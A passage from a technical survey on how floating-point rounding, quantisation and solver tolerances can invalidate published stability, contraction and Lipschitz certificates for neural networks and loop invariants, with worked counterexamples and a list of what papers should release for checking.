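again apart from underflow. If $r + c < 1$, the computed state decays exponentially until it reaches the smallest numbers of the format. In single precision, a neuron with weight 0.95 can get stuck at about $10^{-44}$. For random weights like those above, $c$ is about $7\times10^{-4}$ in single precision, so this argument works for $r = 0.95$ but not for $r = 1-10^{-6}$. In double precision $c$ is about $10^{-12}$ and both rates are safe.

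### Activations that break the slope bounds

The contraction LMI assumes that every difference quotient of $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. An implemented activation may violate both limits.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that softsign, $x/(1+|x|)$, which increases everywhere in exact arithmetic, can decrease in single precision. Its computed value is 0.9375 at $x = 15$ but about 0.93749994 at $x \approx 15.00000286$, which gives a difference quotient of $-1/48$. Representable numbers are farther apart above 16 than below it, so $1+x$ rounds up at the second input and makes the result too small.

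Manino and colleagues tested 57 expected properties of common activation functions, such as monotonicity, symmetry and limits on the slope, on every single-precision input and found that only 44 held. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of functions such as tanh and the exponential to each implementation, so a property that holds with one mathematical library may fail with another.

A library that always returns the representable number nearest to the exact result would preserve monotonicity, since rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, but it would not preserve the upper slope bound. The sigmoid has slope 1/4 at zero, but near $x = 2^{-23}$ its correctly rounded value jumps from 0.5 to $0.5+2^{-24}$ between two neighbouring inputs, giving a difference quotient of about 4 million.

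It is therefore better to keep the exact $\phi$ in the LMI and count the difference between $\phi$ and its implementation as part of $e$. The second softsign value differs from the exact one by only $7\times10^{-8}$. If each of $n$ activations has an error of at most $a$, these errors add at most $a\sqrt n$ to the Euclidean error of a step. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) treats feed-forward networks similarly, with a separate term for the relative error of each activation.

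An accurate tanh adds little to $e$, but small devices often replace tanh with a lookup table. A table with errors of $10^{-3}$ allows a deviation of 0.02 for a single neuron with $r = 0.95$. ReLU and hard tanh, which clips its input to $[-1, 1]$, use only comparisons, so they introduce no rounding.

### Quantised weights and states

Quantisation stores numbers with only a few bits, often as integers times a common scale. It can change the certified property itself. Suppose a designer certifies a ReLU neuron with recurrent weight 0.995 and then rounds the weight to the nearest multiple of 1/64, which is 1. With a positive bias $b$, the original neuron's output settles at $200b$, while the quantised neuron's output grows without limit.

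The remedy is to quantise the weights first and then certify the quantised weights. This also makes an exact rational check faster, because quantised weights are short fractions. If only the original certificate exists, the user can treat the weight change $\Delta W$ as adding an error of at most $\|\Delta W\|\,\|x\|$ at each step. That bounds the deviation from the original network as long as the state stays bounded, but it does not prove that the quantised network contracts.

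If the device also stores the state in fixed-point form, with a fixed number of digits after the binary point, the rounding error is easy to bound. When the stored values are 1/256 apart, rounding changes each coordinate by at most 1/512. For $r = 0.95$ and $P = I$, the deviation is at most 0.04 for one neuron and 0.4 for 100 neurons. Szász and colleagues regard fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to guarantees for deployed networks because its rounding error can be bounded. Unless it overflows, integer addition also gives the same result in any order, which removes one source of uncertainty.

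### Evidence from image classifiers

The most detailed experiments on rounding and Lipschitz bounds concern feed-forward image classifiers. A classifier is robust at an image if no change of size up to $\varepsilon$ alters the predicted class. A Lipschitz-based certifier computes an upper bound $L$ on how fast the predicted class's lead over any other class can change. It certifies the image if the lead over every other class exceeds $L\varepsilon$.

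*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier written and verified in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. The certifier computes in exact rational arithmetic and bounds the norm of each weight matrix from above. Tobler, Syeda and Murray also tested an earlier tool by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson on a network with one input and two weights, $\pm1.2\times10^{-38}$. The network is not constant, since its predicted class changes when the input changes sign. Floating-point imprecision caused the earlier tool to return a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certify every output against input changes of any size. The verified certifier returned a safe bound of $7.3\times10^{-12}$.

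A second fault in the earlier tool came from its power iteration, which added $10^{-9}$ to a norm to avoid dividing by zero. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the layers of an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier in a way that barely changed its true Lipschitz constants. The tool then certified 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at $\varepsilon = 1.58$. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks of that size on 8,682 of the certified images.

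The verified certifier rules out these errors, but its proof still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic. Murray tested whether this assumption matters. A Lipschitz bound usually overestimates a network's sensitivity, so the slack might have been enough to absorb the rounding.

Murray searched near the boundaries between classes and collected 30 false certificates for each of three single-precision models, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. These certificates had radii of only about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. At the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, the search found no false certificates for any test image. The search was not exhaustive, but its results suggest that rounding does little harm in ordinary models of this kind.

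Murray then altered the biases. In the MNIST model, this meant adding $10^6$ to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output biases to cancel the effect. In real arithmetic, the outputs barely change, and the Lipschitz constants, which do not depend on the biases, stay the same. In single precision, the large intermediate values increased the rounding error by about six orders of magnitude, but accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still accepted 9,549 images at the standard radius, and Murray refuted 24 of these certificates (0.25%). The shares refuted for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 were 2.5% and 7.9%. All three percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some counterexamples.

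### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. Let $D_\ell$ bound the distance between the computed and exact outputs of layer $\ell$, and let $R_\ell$ bound the norm of the exact output, both for every input within $\varepsilon$ of the image. For ReLU layers, and leaving out a tiny underflow term,

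$$D_\ell = \big(\|W_\ell\| + c_\ell\,\big\||W_\ell|\big\|\big)D_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,\big\||W_\ell|\big\|\,R_{\ell-1} + u\|b_\ell\|,$$

with $D_0 = 0$ and $c_\ell \approx (n_\ell+1)u$ for a layer with $n_\ell$ inputs. The first term carries the earlier error forward, and the other two add the layer's own rounding. At each layer, the method also checks that no number overflows.

The lead of the predicted class must exceed $L\varepsilon + E_0 + E_\varepsilon$, where $E_0$ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original image and $E_\varepsilon$ bounds it at any changed image. Both error terms are necessary because the Lipschitz constant $L$ applies only to the network in exact arithmetic, while the leads at the original and changed images are computed in floating point.

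The new certifier rejected all the false certificates Murray had found. The table shows its effect on the percentage of test examples that are both correctly classified and certified. The last column uses bounds tightened with measurements from a double-precision run of the same network. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and the EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

| Dataset | Real arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
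|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 is due to the task, not the size of the network, since the EMNIST ByClass model has the same hidden layers. CIFAR-10 inputs have a large norm compared with $\varepsilon$, so the rounding allowance is large compared with $L\varepsilon$. In double precision the allowance caused no loss, and in half precision the method certified no examples.

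### What carries over to recurrent networks

None of these classifiers is recurrent, and their Lipschitz constants come from products of matrix norms, not semidefinite programs. The percentages of refuted images therefore do not predict how often a stability certificate fails. A classifier's output can also change abruptly at a boundary between classes, whereas rounding makes a contracting network drift by only a bounded amount.

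The error recursion carries over to a recurrent network, but the network applies the same $W$ at every step, so Murray's bound would multiply the old error by at least $\|W\|$ each time. In the two-neuron network from the section on exact rational checking, $\|W\|$ is about 1.21. With a fresh error of $6\times10^{-8}$ per step, the bound reaches about 43 after 100 steps and keeps growing. The LMI certificate makes a useful rounding bound possible for a network that runs indefinitely. With $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ and $r = 7/8$, it limits the deviation at every step to $\sqrt4 \cdot 8 \cdot 6\times10^{-8}$, or about $10^{-6}$.

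Large biases are also dangerous in the running network. The contraction LMI does not contain the bias, so the certificate stays valid when the bias changes. But if the bias moves a ReLU neuron's equilibrium from about 1 to $10^6$, neighbouring single-precision states are 1/16 apart. One rounding can then cause an error of 0.03, and for $r = 0.95$ the deviation can reach about 0.6 instead of $10^{-6}$. A user therefore needs to know $P$, $L$ and $r$ and also bounds on the states and inputs.

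At any step, the error of a single-precision trajectory is at most its measured distance from the double-precision trajectory plus the proved error bound for the double-precision trajectory. The combined bound holds only for the inputs that the user ran.

### Recurrent networks and controllers

In a control loop, only the controller rounds, but its rounding errors reach the physical machine through its output. The bound $e/(1-r)$ applies to the whole loop if $e$ measures the effect of those errors on the next state. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) accounted for finite-precision errors when designing linear controllers. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend the idea to neural controllers. They treat finite-precision error as a bounded perturbation and aim to prove that the system never enters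 a forbidden state, however long it runs. This property, called safety, is different from convergence.

Many stability proofs still omit rounding. *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* criticises current safety checks for assuming real arithmetic when embedded controllers often use fixed-point numbers. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses an LMI to prove global exponential stability for controllers whose internal vector $\eta$ solves an equation of the form $\eta = \phi(W\eta + Uy)$, where $y$ is the measurement. The proof requires this equation to hold exactly. An iterative solver stops at an approximate solution, so $e$ should include the stopping error as well as the rounding error.

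Software verifiers can in principle analyse a network's code, including all its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems, 80 of which concern recurrent networks with at most 64 neurons and four time steps. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of all 912 problems and wrong answers for 3%. Even a correct answer for four steps would not prove stability, which concerns an unlimited number of steps. There does not yet seem to be a version of the LMI contraction certificate for recurrent networks with a proved floating-point bound, although the recursion above provides most of what it would need.

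## How published neural certificates would fare

No known study has systematically re-checked published neural stability certificates, so the share that would pass is unknown. The closest audit is from program verification, where researchers use the same sum-of-squares method to prove that a program's variables stay within safe limits.

### An audit of loop invariants

An invariant of a program loop is a set that contains every initial state and that no step of the program can leave. The level sets of a Lyapunov function are invariants too, so the two kinds of proof can fail in the same ways. Martin-Dorel and Roux tested ValidSDP on benchmarks that include 18 polynomials proposed as invariants of five small loops. The table gives the 2017 outcome for each polynomial, by degree.

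| Loop | Variables | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ex4 | 2 | false | false | true, unproved | undecided |
| ex5 | 3 | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| ex6 | 4 | proved | proved | – | – |
| ex7 | 2 | false | proved | true, unproved | undecided |
| ex8 | 2 | proved | undecided | undecided | undecided |

The floating-point check proved eight of the 18 claimed invariants. Seven of these proofs also succeeded inside Coq, while the proof for ex5 at degree 10 succeeded only outside it, in 151 seconds. Three of the claimed invariants are false, with easily found counterexamples. Two others were proved with a different solver or some symbolic preprocessing, and an updated ValidSDP later proved one of these, ex4 at degree 8, inside Coq. The exact-arithmetic tool by Monniaux and Corbineau proved only one of the 18, ex8 at degree 4.

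Three false results out of 18 do not give a failure rate for neural certificates, because every certificate in the sample is a sum of squares. The sample also covers only five loops, two of which account for all three failures.

### Where the false invariants came from

Adjé, Garoche and Magron (2015), in *Property-based Polynomial Invariant Generation using Sums-of-Squares Optimization*, introduced the five loops. In ex4, the state starts with $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.2. Each step replaces $x$ by

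$$T(x) = \begin{cases} (x_1^2+x_2^3,\ \ x_1^3+x_2^2) & \text{if } x_1^2+x_2^2 \le 1, \\ \big(\tfrac12x_1^3+\tfrac25x_2^2,\ \ \tfrac{3}{10}(x_2^2-2x_1^2)\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To prove that the state stays bounded, the method looks for a polynomial $p$ and the smallest number $w$ such that $p \le 0$ at every initial state and, for all $x$ in the plane,

$$p(T(x)) \le p(x), \qquad \|x\|^2 \le w + p(x).$$

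The states with $p \le 0$ then form an invariant, and none of them has a squared norm above $w$. MOSEK returned $w = 639$, 17.4, 2.44 and 2.02 for polynomials of degree 4, 6, 8 and 10. The published polynomial of degree 6, arranged by powers of $x_2$, is

$$\begin{aligned} p ={}& -2.510902467 - 0.0050x_1 + 3.0998x_1^2 - 3.0297x_1^3 + 1.6042x_1^4 - 0.2084x_1^5 + 0.0098x_1^6 \\ & + x_2\,(-0.0148 + 1.5266x_1 - 1.9133x_1^2 + 0.0512x_1^3 + 0.5866x_1^4 - 0.0320x_1^5) \\ & + x_2^2\,(2.5924 - 1.8122x_1 - 4.4430x_1^2 + 2.2410x_1^3 - 0.0232x_1^4) \\ & + x_2^3\,(-0.8037 - 1.8926x_1 + 1.5714x_1^2 + 0.2660x_1^3) \\ & + x_2^4\,(0.5464 - 0.0890x_1 + 0.7746x_1^2) + x_2^5\,(-0.9656 + 0.9200x_1) + 0.6411x_2^6. \end{aligned}$$

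Roux showed graphically that this set is not invariant, and the point $(2, -1)$ confirms it. There $p$ is about −0.73, so the point belongs to the set. The next state is $(4.4, -2.1)$, where $p$ is about 49, so it lies outside the set.

A single coefficient also exposes the certificate. Outside the unit disc, the method proves the first inequality by writing

$$p(x) - p(T(x)) = \sigma(x) + \mu(x)\,(\|x\|^2-1)$$

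with sums of squares $\sigma$ and $\mu$. The coefficient of $x_1^{18}$ on the right cannot be negative. On the left it is $-0.0098 \times 0.5^6$, or about $-1.5\times10^{-4}$, so the equation is off by at least that much.

MOSEK returned a bound at all four degrees, but the two inequalities have no solution of any degree, so a more accurate solver would not have helped. If the loop starts at $(3, 0)$, the state grows without limit, because whenever $x_1 \ge 3$ the next $x_1$ is at least $0.5x_1^3 \ge 4.5x_1$. But if $p$ satisfied both inequalities, it would never increase from step to step, and $\|x\|^2$ could never exceed $w + p(3, 0)$.

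The bounds are still true. The map $T$ sends the square $|x_1| \le 1$, $|x_2| \le 1$ into itself. Inside the unit disc, this follows from $x_1^2+|x_2|^3 \le 1$ and $|x_1|^3+x_2^2 \le 1$. Outside it, the coordinates of $T(x)$ are at most 0.9 and 0.6 in absolute value. An initial state with $x_1 > 1$ enters the square after one step. The squared norm therefore never exceeds 2, which is below all four published values.

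So the certificate is invalid, but the claim is true. The degree-8 benchmark differs in that the conditions meant to produce its polynomial have no solution, yet the polynomial still defines an invariant. This is possible because an invariant only requires that $p(x) \le 0$ implies $p(T(x)) \le 0$, whereas the method required $p$ not to increase anywhere in the plane.

The printed coefficients may not be exactly those that the solver returned. Adjé and colleagues describe the degree-6 set as containing the whole square $[-1.5, 1.5]^2$, but the printed $p$ is about 0.88 at $(1.5, 0)$. The argument from the diverging trajectory does not depend on the coefficients.

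The third false invariant belongs to ex7, which has the same $T$ but starts with both coordinates between 0.5 and 0.7. Here the aim is to prove that the state never enters the disc of radius ½ around $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The method replaces $\|x\|^2$ by

$$\tfrac14 - (x_1+\tfrac12)^2 - (x_2+\tfrac12)^2,$$

which is non-negative exactly on the disc, so a proof needs a negative $w$. At degree 4, MOSEK returned $w = 0.25$. The zero polynomial already achieves this, so the false invariant may have been little more than rounding noise. Only degree 10 gave a negative $w$, and that invariant is still undecided.

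Again a short argument proves the claim, because $x_1$ always stays positive and the forbidden disc contains only points with $x_1 \le 0$. Suppose $x_1 > 0$ and $x$ lies outside the unit disc. The next state $y$ has $y_1 \ge 0.5x_1^3$ and $y_2 \ge -0.6x_1^2$. If $y_2$ is negative, then $|y_2|^3 \le 0.216x_1^6 < 0.25x_1^6 \le y_1^2$, so $y_1^2+y_2^3$ is positive. After a step inside the unit disc, the second coordinate is positive, so this sum is positive too.

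Such SOS problems are riskier than plain LMIs because their certificates have to satisfy equations and, as Monniaux argued, the reduction to an SDP often leaves no margin. Composition also raises the degree. For example, composing a polynomial of degree 6 with a cubic step gives a condition of degree 18, and an error of $10^{-8}$ in the coefficient of $x_1^{18}$ contributes more than 1 when $|x_1|$ exceeds 2.8. In an LMI, the error and the margin both multiply the square of the state, so an error smaller than the margin is harmless however large the state is.

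### What the neural papers report

The table compares the loop invariants with three neural papers.

| Work | Claim | Solver | Stated tolerance | Required margin | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjé and colleagues | loops stay bounded or avoid a region | MOSEK | none | none | the loops and one polynomial |
| Korda | global stability of random linear systems with ReLU controllers | MOSEK | none | none | code |
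| Detailleur and colleagues | global stability of one loop, local stability of another | MOSEK | $10^{-6}$ | none | the first loop, and one matrix per loop to three digits |
| Syed and Hu | Lipschitz bounds for feedforward networks | not needed | – | set by the constant $c$ | trained networks, and code that generates random ones |

None of the three neural papers reports a rigorous check of its numbers, and nobody else seems to have published a check of them. Korda comes closest to acknowledging the gap, describing stability as certified "up to the floating point error of the SDP solver". Whether a certificate would pass a rigorous check depends mainly on how its designer posed the problem.

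### Inequalities with room to spare

Plain LMIs that a solver satisfied with a margin and without an objective are the most likely to survive. The condition for neural controllers from which Zhang and Xu start, and which appears to go back to Yin, Seiler and Arcak, can be of this kind. It consists of a strict inequality for the decrease of $x^\top Px$ and, for each neuron $i$ in the first layer, the condition

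$$\begin{pmatrix} a_i^2 & w_i \\ w_i^\top & P \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

Here $w_i$ is the neuron's row of weights and $a_i$ is how far its input may move from equilibrium. The condition keeps the ellipsoid $x^\top Px \le 1$ inside the region where $|w_ix| \le a_i$.

If the designer makes the ellipsoid as large as possible, it touches the edge of that region and some of these matrices become singular. This is easy to repair by multiplying $P$ and all the multipliers by $1+\delta$, which only rescales the decrease inequality but gives the other conditions a margin. The ellipsoid shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\delta}$, so $\delta = 10^{-6}$ reduces its radius by about one part in two million.

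Korda's examples belong here too, although they come from an SOS method. The test controllers have no biases, and every polynomial in the conditions has degree at most two. The quadratic terms of any solution then satisfy the conditions by themselves, so the user can discard the rest. Substituting $x^+ = Ax + Bu$ and the linear equations of the network removes further unknowns. This leaves an LMI in the matrix of $V$ and the multipliers of the ReLU equations.

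This LMI probably has a margin in most of the examples. The condition requires $V$ to fall by at least $\|x\|^2$, and doubling $V$ and the multipliers doubles the decrease. The search also had no objective that would push the solution to the boundary. Korda generated systems with up to 50 states, and the SDP was feasible for every stable one and infeasible for every unstable one. This agreement is encouraging, but stability was known in advance only because Korda built it into the systems. A designer who doesn't know whether a system is stable would need the rigorous check.

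### Gains quoted to several digits

When a paper minimises a gain and prints the result, its matrices will usually fail a strict check. LipSDP, for instance, minimises the squared Lipschitz bound $\gamma$, so its matrix is nearly singular at the solution. A slightly larger bound nearly always fixes this.

Rounding a bound for print can introduce a larger error than the solver does. Syed and Hu give bounds to two decimals, which range from 0.07 to 0.09 for random networks with 100 layers of 160 neurons. If they rounded to the nearest value, a printed 0.07 could stand for a computed bound of up to 0.075, which is 7% higher. Upper bounds should always be rounded up so that the printed value is never below the computed one.

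A claimed bound may be true even if its multipliers fail the test. On the trained MNIST networks, for instance, ECLipsE-Shift gave smaller bounds than ECLipsE-Fast, and if the smaller bound is valid, the larger one is true. These methods usually overestimate the Lipschitz constant by much more than any rounding error, so a numerical error is likely to make the claim false only where the bound is almost exact, as for the single neuron with contraction rate $|w|$.

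### A printed sum-of-squares certificate

Detailleur and colleagues publish enough of one certificate to show how such a result can fail. Their first example is a mass-spring-damper system with a smooth saturating controller. The loop's implicit equations have a unique solution if $2I - D - D^\top \succ 0$, where $D$ contains the feedback weights among the equations' unknowns. With the published constants, the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is about 0.19, so this part of the proof is safe.

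The Lyapunov function is $V(x) = \beta(x)^\top P\,\beta(x)$ with $\beta = (1, x_1, x_2, x_1^2, x_1x_2, x_2^2)$. The printed $P$ has a zero in the corner, which makes $V(0) = 0$. But the next two entries in the first row are $9.10\times10^{-8}$ and $-1.31\times10^{-7}$, so $V$ contains the linear terms

$$1.82\times10^{-7}x_1 - 2.62\times10^{-7}x_2.$$

Detailleur and colleagues prove that any function meeting their global conditions has its strict minimum at the origin. The printed $V$ has non-zero linear terms, so its minimum is not at the origin and it cannot meet the conditions exactly. It falls to about $-3\times10^{-17}$ near the origin, and it increases from some states within a few times $10^{-10}$ of the origin.

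Deleting the first row and column of $P$ fixes the fault, because it removes the linear terms and leaves a positive definite matrix. Linearising the loop at the origin shows that the repaired $V$ falls by at least about $30\|x\|^2$ per step near the origin. The condition requires only $\|x\|^2$, so the local part of the claim is true. Confirming global stability would also require the polynomials that prove the decrease far from the origin, which the paper does not print.

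The second example is a ReLU network trained to imitate a more complicated controller. The certified region consists of the states with $\sigma_q(x) \le 2.84$, where $\sigma_q$ should be a sum of squares that is zero at the origin. Again the printed matrix gives small linear terms, so $\sigma_q$ takes values of about $-10^{-10}$ and is not a sum of squares. This does not matter, because the theorem uses that property only to ensure that the region contains the origin, which it clearly does.

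More worryingly, the solver reported one of the algorithm's two SDPs infeasible in the final iteration, which Detailleur and colleagues attribute to numerical tolerances. The algorithm alternates between these SDPs, and each has a solution in exact arithmetic because the previous answer satisfies it. So either the solver's report was wrong or the previous answer was not an exact solution. Readers can't tell which, because the paper includes neither the network's weights nor the Lyapunov function for this example.

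### Networks that are stable by construction

A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) combines a linear update with neurons that may depend on one another within the same time step:

$$x^+ = Ax + B_1w + B_2u, \qquad w = \phi(C_1x + D_{11}w + D_{12}u),$$

leaving out the biases. If $D_{11}$ is not zero, $w$ appears on both sides, and the network has to solve an equation to find it. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* shows that such models can represent all stable linear systems, all deep feedforward networks and all previously known sets of contracting recurrent networks.

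To keep the contraction inequality linear during training, *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* uses new unknowns, which amount to $F = EA$, $B = EB_1$, $C = LC_1$ and $D = LD_{11}$ for an invertible matrix $E$ and diagonal multipliers $L$. The network contracts if

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} E+E^\top-P & -F & -B \\ -F^\top & P & -C^\top \\ -B^\top & -C & 2L-D-D^\top \end{pmatrix} \succ 0.$$

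The lower right block also guarantees that the equation for $w$ has exactly one solution.

*Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes two ways to use this inequality in training. The convex parameterisation constrains the new unknowns to satisfy $H \succ 0$, so the result resembles any other LMI certificate. The direct parameterisation removes the constraint. For example, one can choose any square matrix $X$, set $H = X^\top X + \varepsilon I$ for a small $\varepsilon > 0$, and read $P$, $F$, $B$ and $C$ off the blocks of $H$. The diagonal blocks then determine suitable $E$ and $D$ for a chosen $L$. Every $X$ gives a contracting network, so an ordinary training algorithm can change $X$ freely without an SDP solver.

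The guarantee applies to exact numbers, but running the network requires computing $A = E^{-1}F$, $B_1 = E^{-1}B$, $C_1 = L^{-1}C$ and $D_{11} = L^{-1}D$, and the computer stores rounded results. If $E$ is nearly singular, the error can be much larger than the unit roundoff.

Rounding can even leave the network without an output. Suppose a single neuron satisfies $w = \max(dw+v,\ 0)$, with $L = 1$ and the last entry of $H$ equal to $10^{-8}$. Then $2-2d = 10^{-8}$, so $d = 1 - 5\times10^{-9}$, and the solution for $v > 0$ is $w = 2\times10^8v$. In single precision, $d$ rounds to 1 and the equation becomes $w = w + v$, which has no solution when $v > 0$. Similarly, a state weight of $1-10^{-8}$ rounds to 1, and the network no longer contracts.

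Such extreme values are avoidable. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, for instance, $d$ in this example is at most 0.9995, and rounding does not matter. A designer can also check the stored weights directly. They define a contracting network if

$$\begin{pmatrix} P & -C_1^\top L \\ -LC_1 & 2L-LD_{11}-D_{11}^\top L \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} A^\top \\ B_1^\top \end{pmatrix} P \begin{pmatrix} A & B_1 \end{pmatrix} \succ 0.$$

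For $A = 0$, $B_1 = I$, $C_1 = W$ and $D_{11} = 0$, this is the certificate $-M \succ 0$ for an ordinary recurrent network with $r = 1$. Most networks built this way should pass, because training rarely favours a nearly singular $H$. The exceptions would be networks trained on tasks that reward long memory, where training pushes the contraction rate towards 1.

### Faults outside the matrices

Checking the matrices cannot reveal that the theorem needs another condition. An example is the unstable system $x^+ = 2x$ that Detailleur and colleagues discuss. There, the decrease of $V(x) = \tfrac15(x^2-4)^2$ for $|x| \le \tfrac12$ follows from the identity

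$$V(x) - V(2x) - x^2 - x^4\big(\tfrac14-x^2\big) = (x^3-1.625x)^2 + 1.159375\,x^2.$$

This is exact, so rational arithmetic would confirm it. The corresponding Gram matrix can even be positive definite, so Rump's test would also accept it.

The proof fails only at the second SDP, which searches for a number $\gamma > V(0)$ such that all states with $V(x) \le \gamma$ satisfy $|x| \le \tfrac12$. No such $\gamma$ exists, because $V$ is zero at $x = \pm2$. A reader who receives only the first certificate would find nothing wrong with it.

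Detailleur and colleagues propose two solutions. One is to allow only functions that are zero at the origin and positive elsewhere in the region, which guarantees that a suitable $\gamma$ exists, although finding it still takes a second SDP. The other is to prove in the same SDP that the region itself is invariant. Global claims need no extra condition of this kind, because no trajectory can leave the whole space.

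A matrix test also cannot detect wrong assumptions about the activation. A local certificate for a tanh controller may assume that $\tanh v \ge \alpha v$ for $0 \le v \le 1$. The largest valid $\alpha$ is $\tanh 1 = 0.76159\ldots$, so if the designer rounds it up to 0.762, the inequality fails at $v = 1$ and the certificate does not cover tanh.

Errors in the opposite direction are safe. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects earlier papers that gave the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid as 1 instead of the exact value, ¼. A certificate based on 1 is valid but weaker than necessary. For the neuron $x^+ = \mathrm{sigmoid}(2x)$, it cannot prove contraction, whereas the correct constant proves contraction at a rate of ½.

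The assumed equilibrium can also be slightly wrong. Detailleur and colleagues adjusted the trained network's output layer so that the controller's output at the origin is zero. Rounding in the stored numbers often leaves such an output about $10^{-16}$ away from zero. The origin is then not an equilibrium, so the claim that trajectories converge to it is false as stated. Usually a stable equilibrium lies very close by, and the designer can centre the certificate there.

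### What a paper must release

To let others check a certificate, a paper should release the following:

- **The network exactly as stored,** in a binary or hexadecimal format. Code that generates random networks is a poor substitute. Syed and Hu could compare their bounds with ECLipsE-Fast on the same trained MNIST networks because Xu and Sivaranjani had published the weights. For the random networks they had only the code and had to generate new ones.
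- **The certificate matrices in full precision.** If a paper prints the $P$ of a 1,000-neuron network to four decimals, rounding can shift an eigenvalue of $M$ by up to 0.05. The same matrix takes about 4 megabytes in double precision.
- **Every polynomial in an SOS proof,** with its list of monomials and its Gram matrix. The Lyapunov function alone does not prove its own decrease.
- **All assumptions of the theorem.** These include the activation and its slope bounds, the ranges of the neurons' inputs, the equilibrium, the region and, for a local claim, the value of $\gamma$ with its own certificate.
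- **The claimed constant as an exact number,** rounded in the safe direction. For a Lipschitz bound or a contraction rate, this means rounding up.
- **The solver, its version, its tolerances and its final status,** together with the margin measured after the run. These do not prove anything, but they help to explain a failure.
- **A short script that assembles the matrices from these files and runs a rigorous test.**

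If the matrices are lost, others can solve the SDP again from the weights and look for a new certificate, but without the weights they can check neither the certificate nor the claim.
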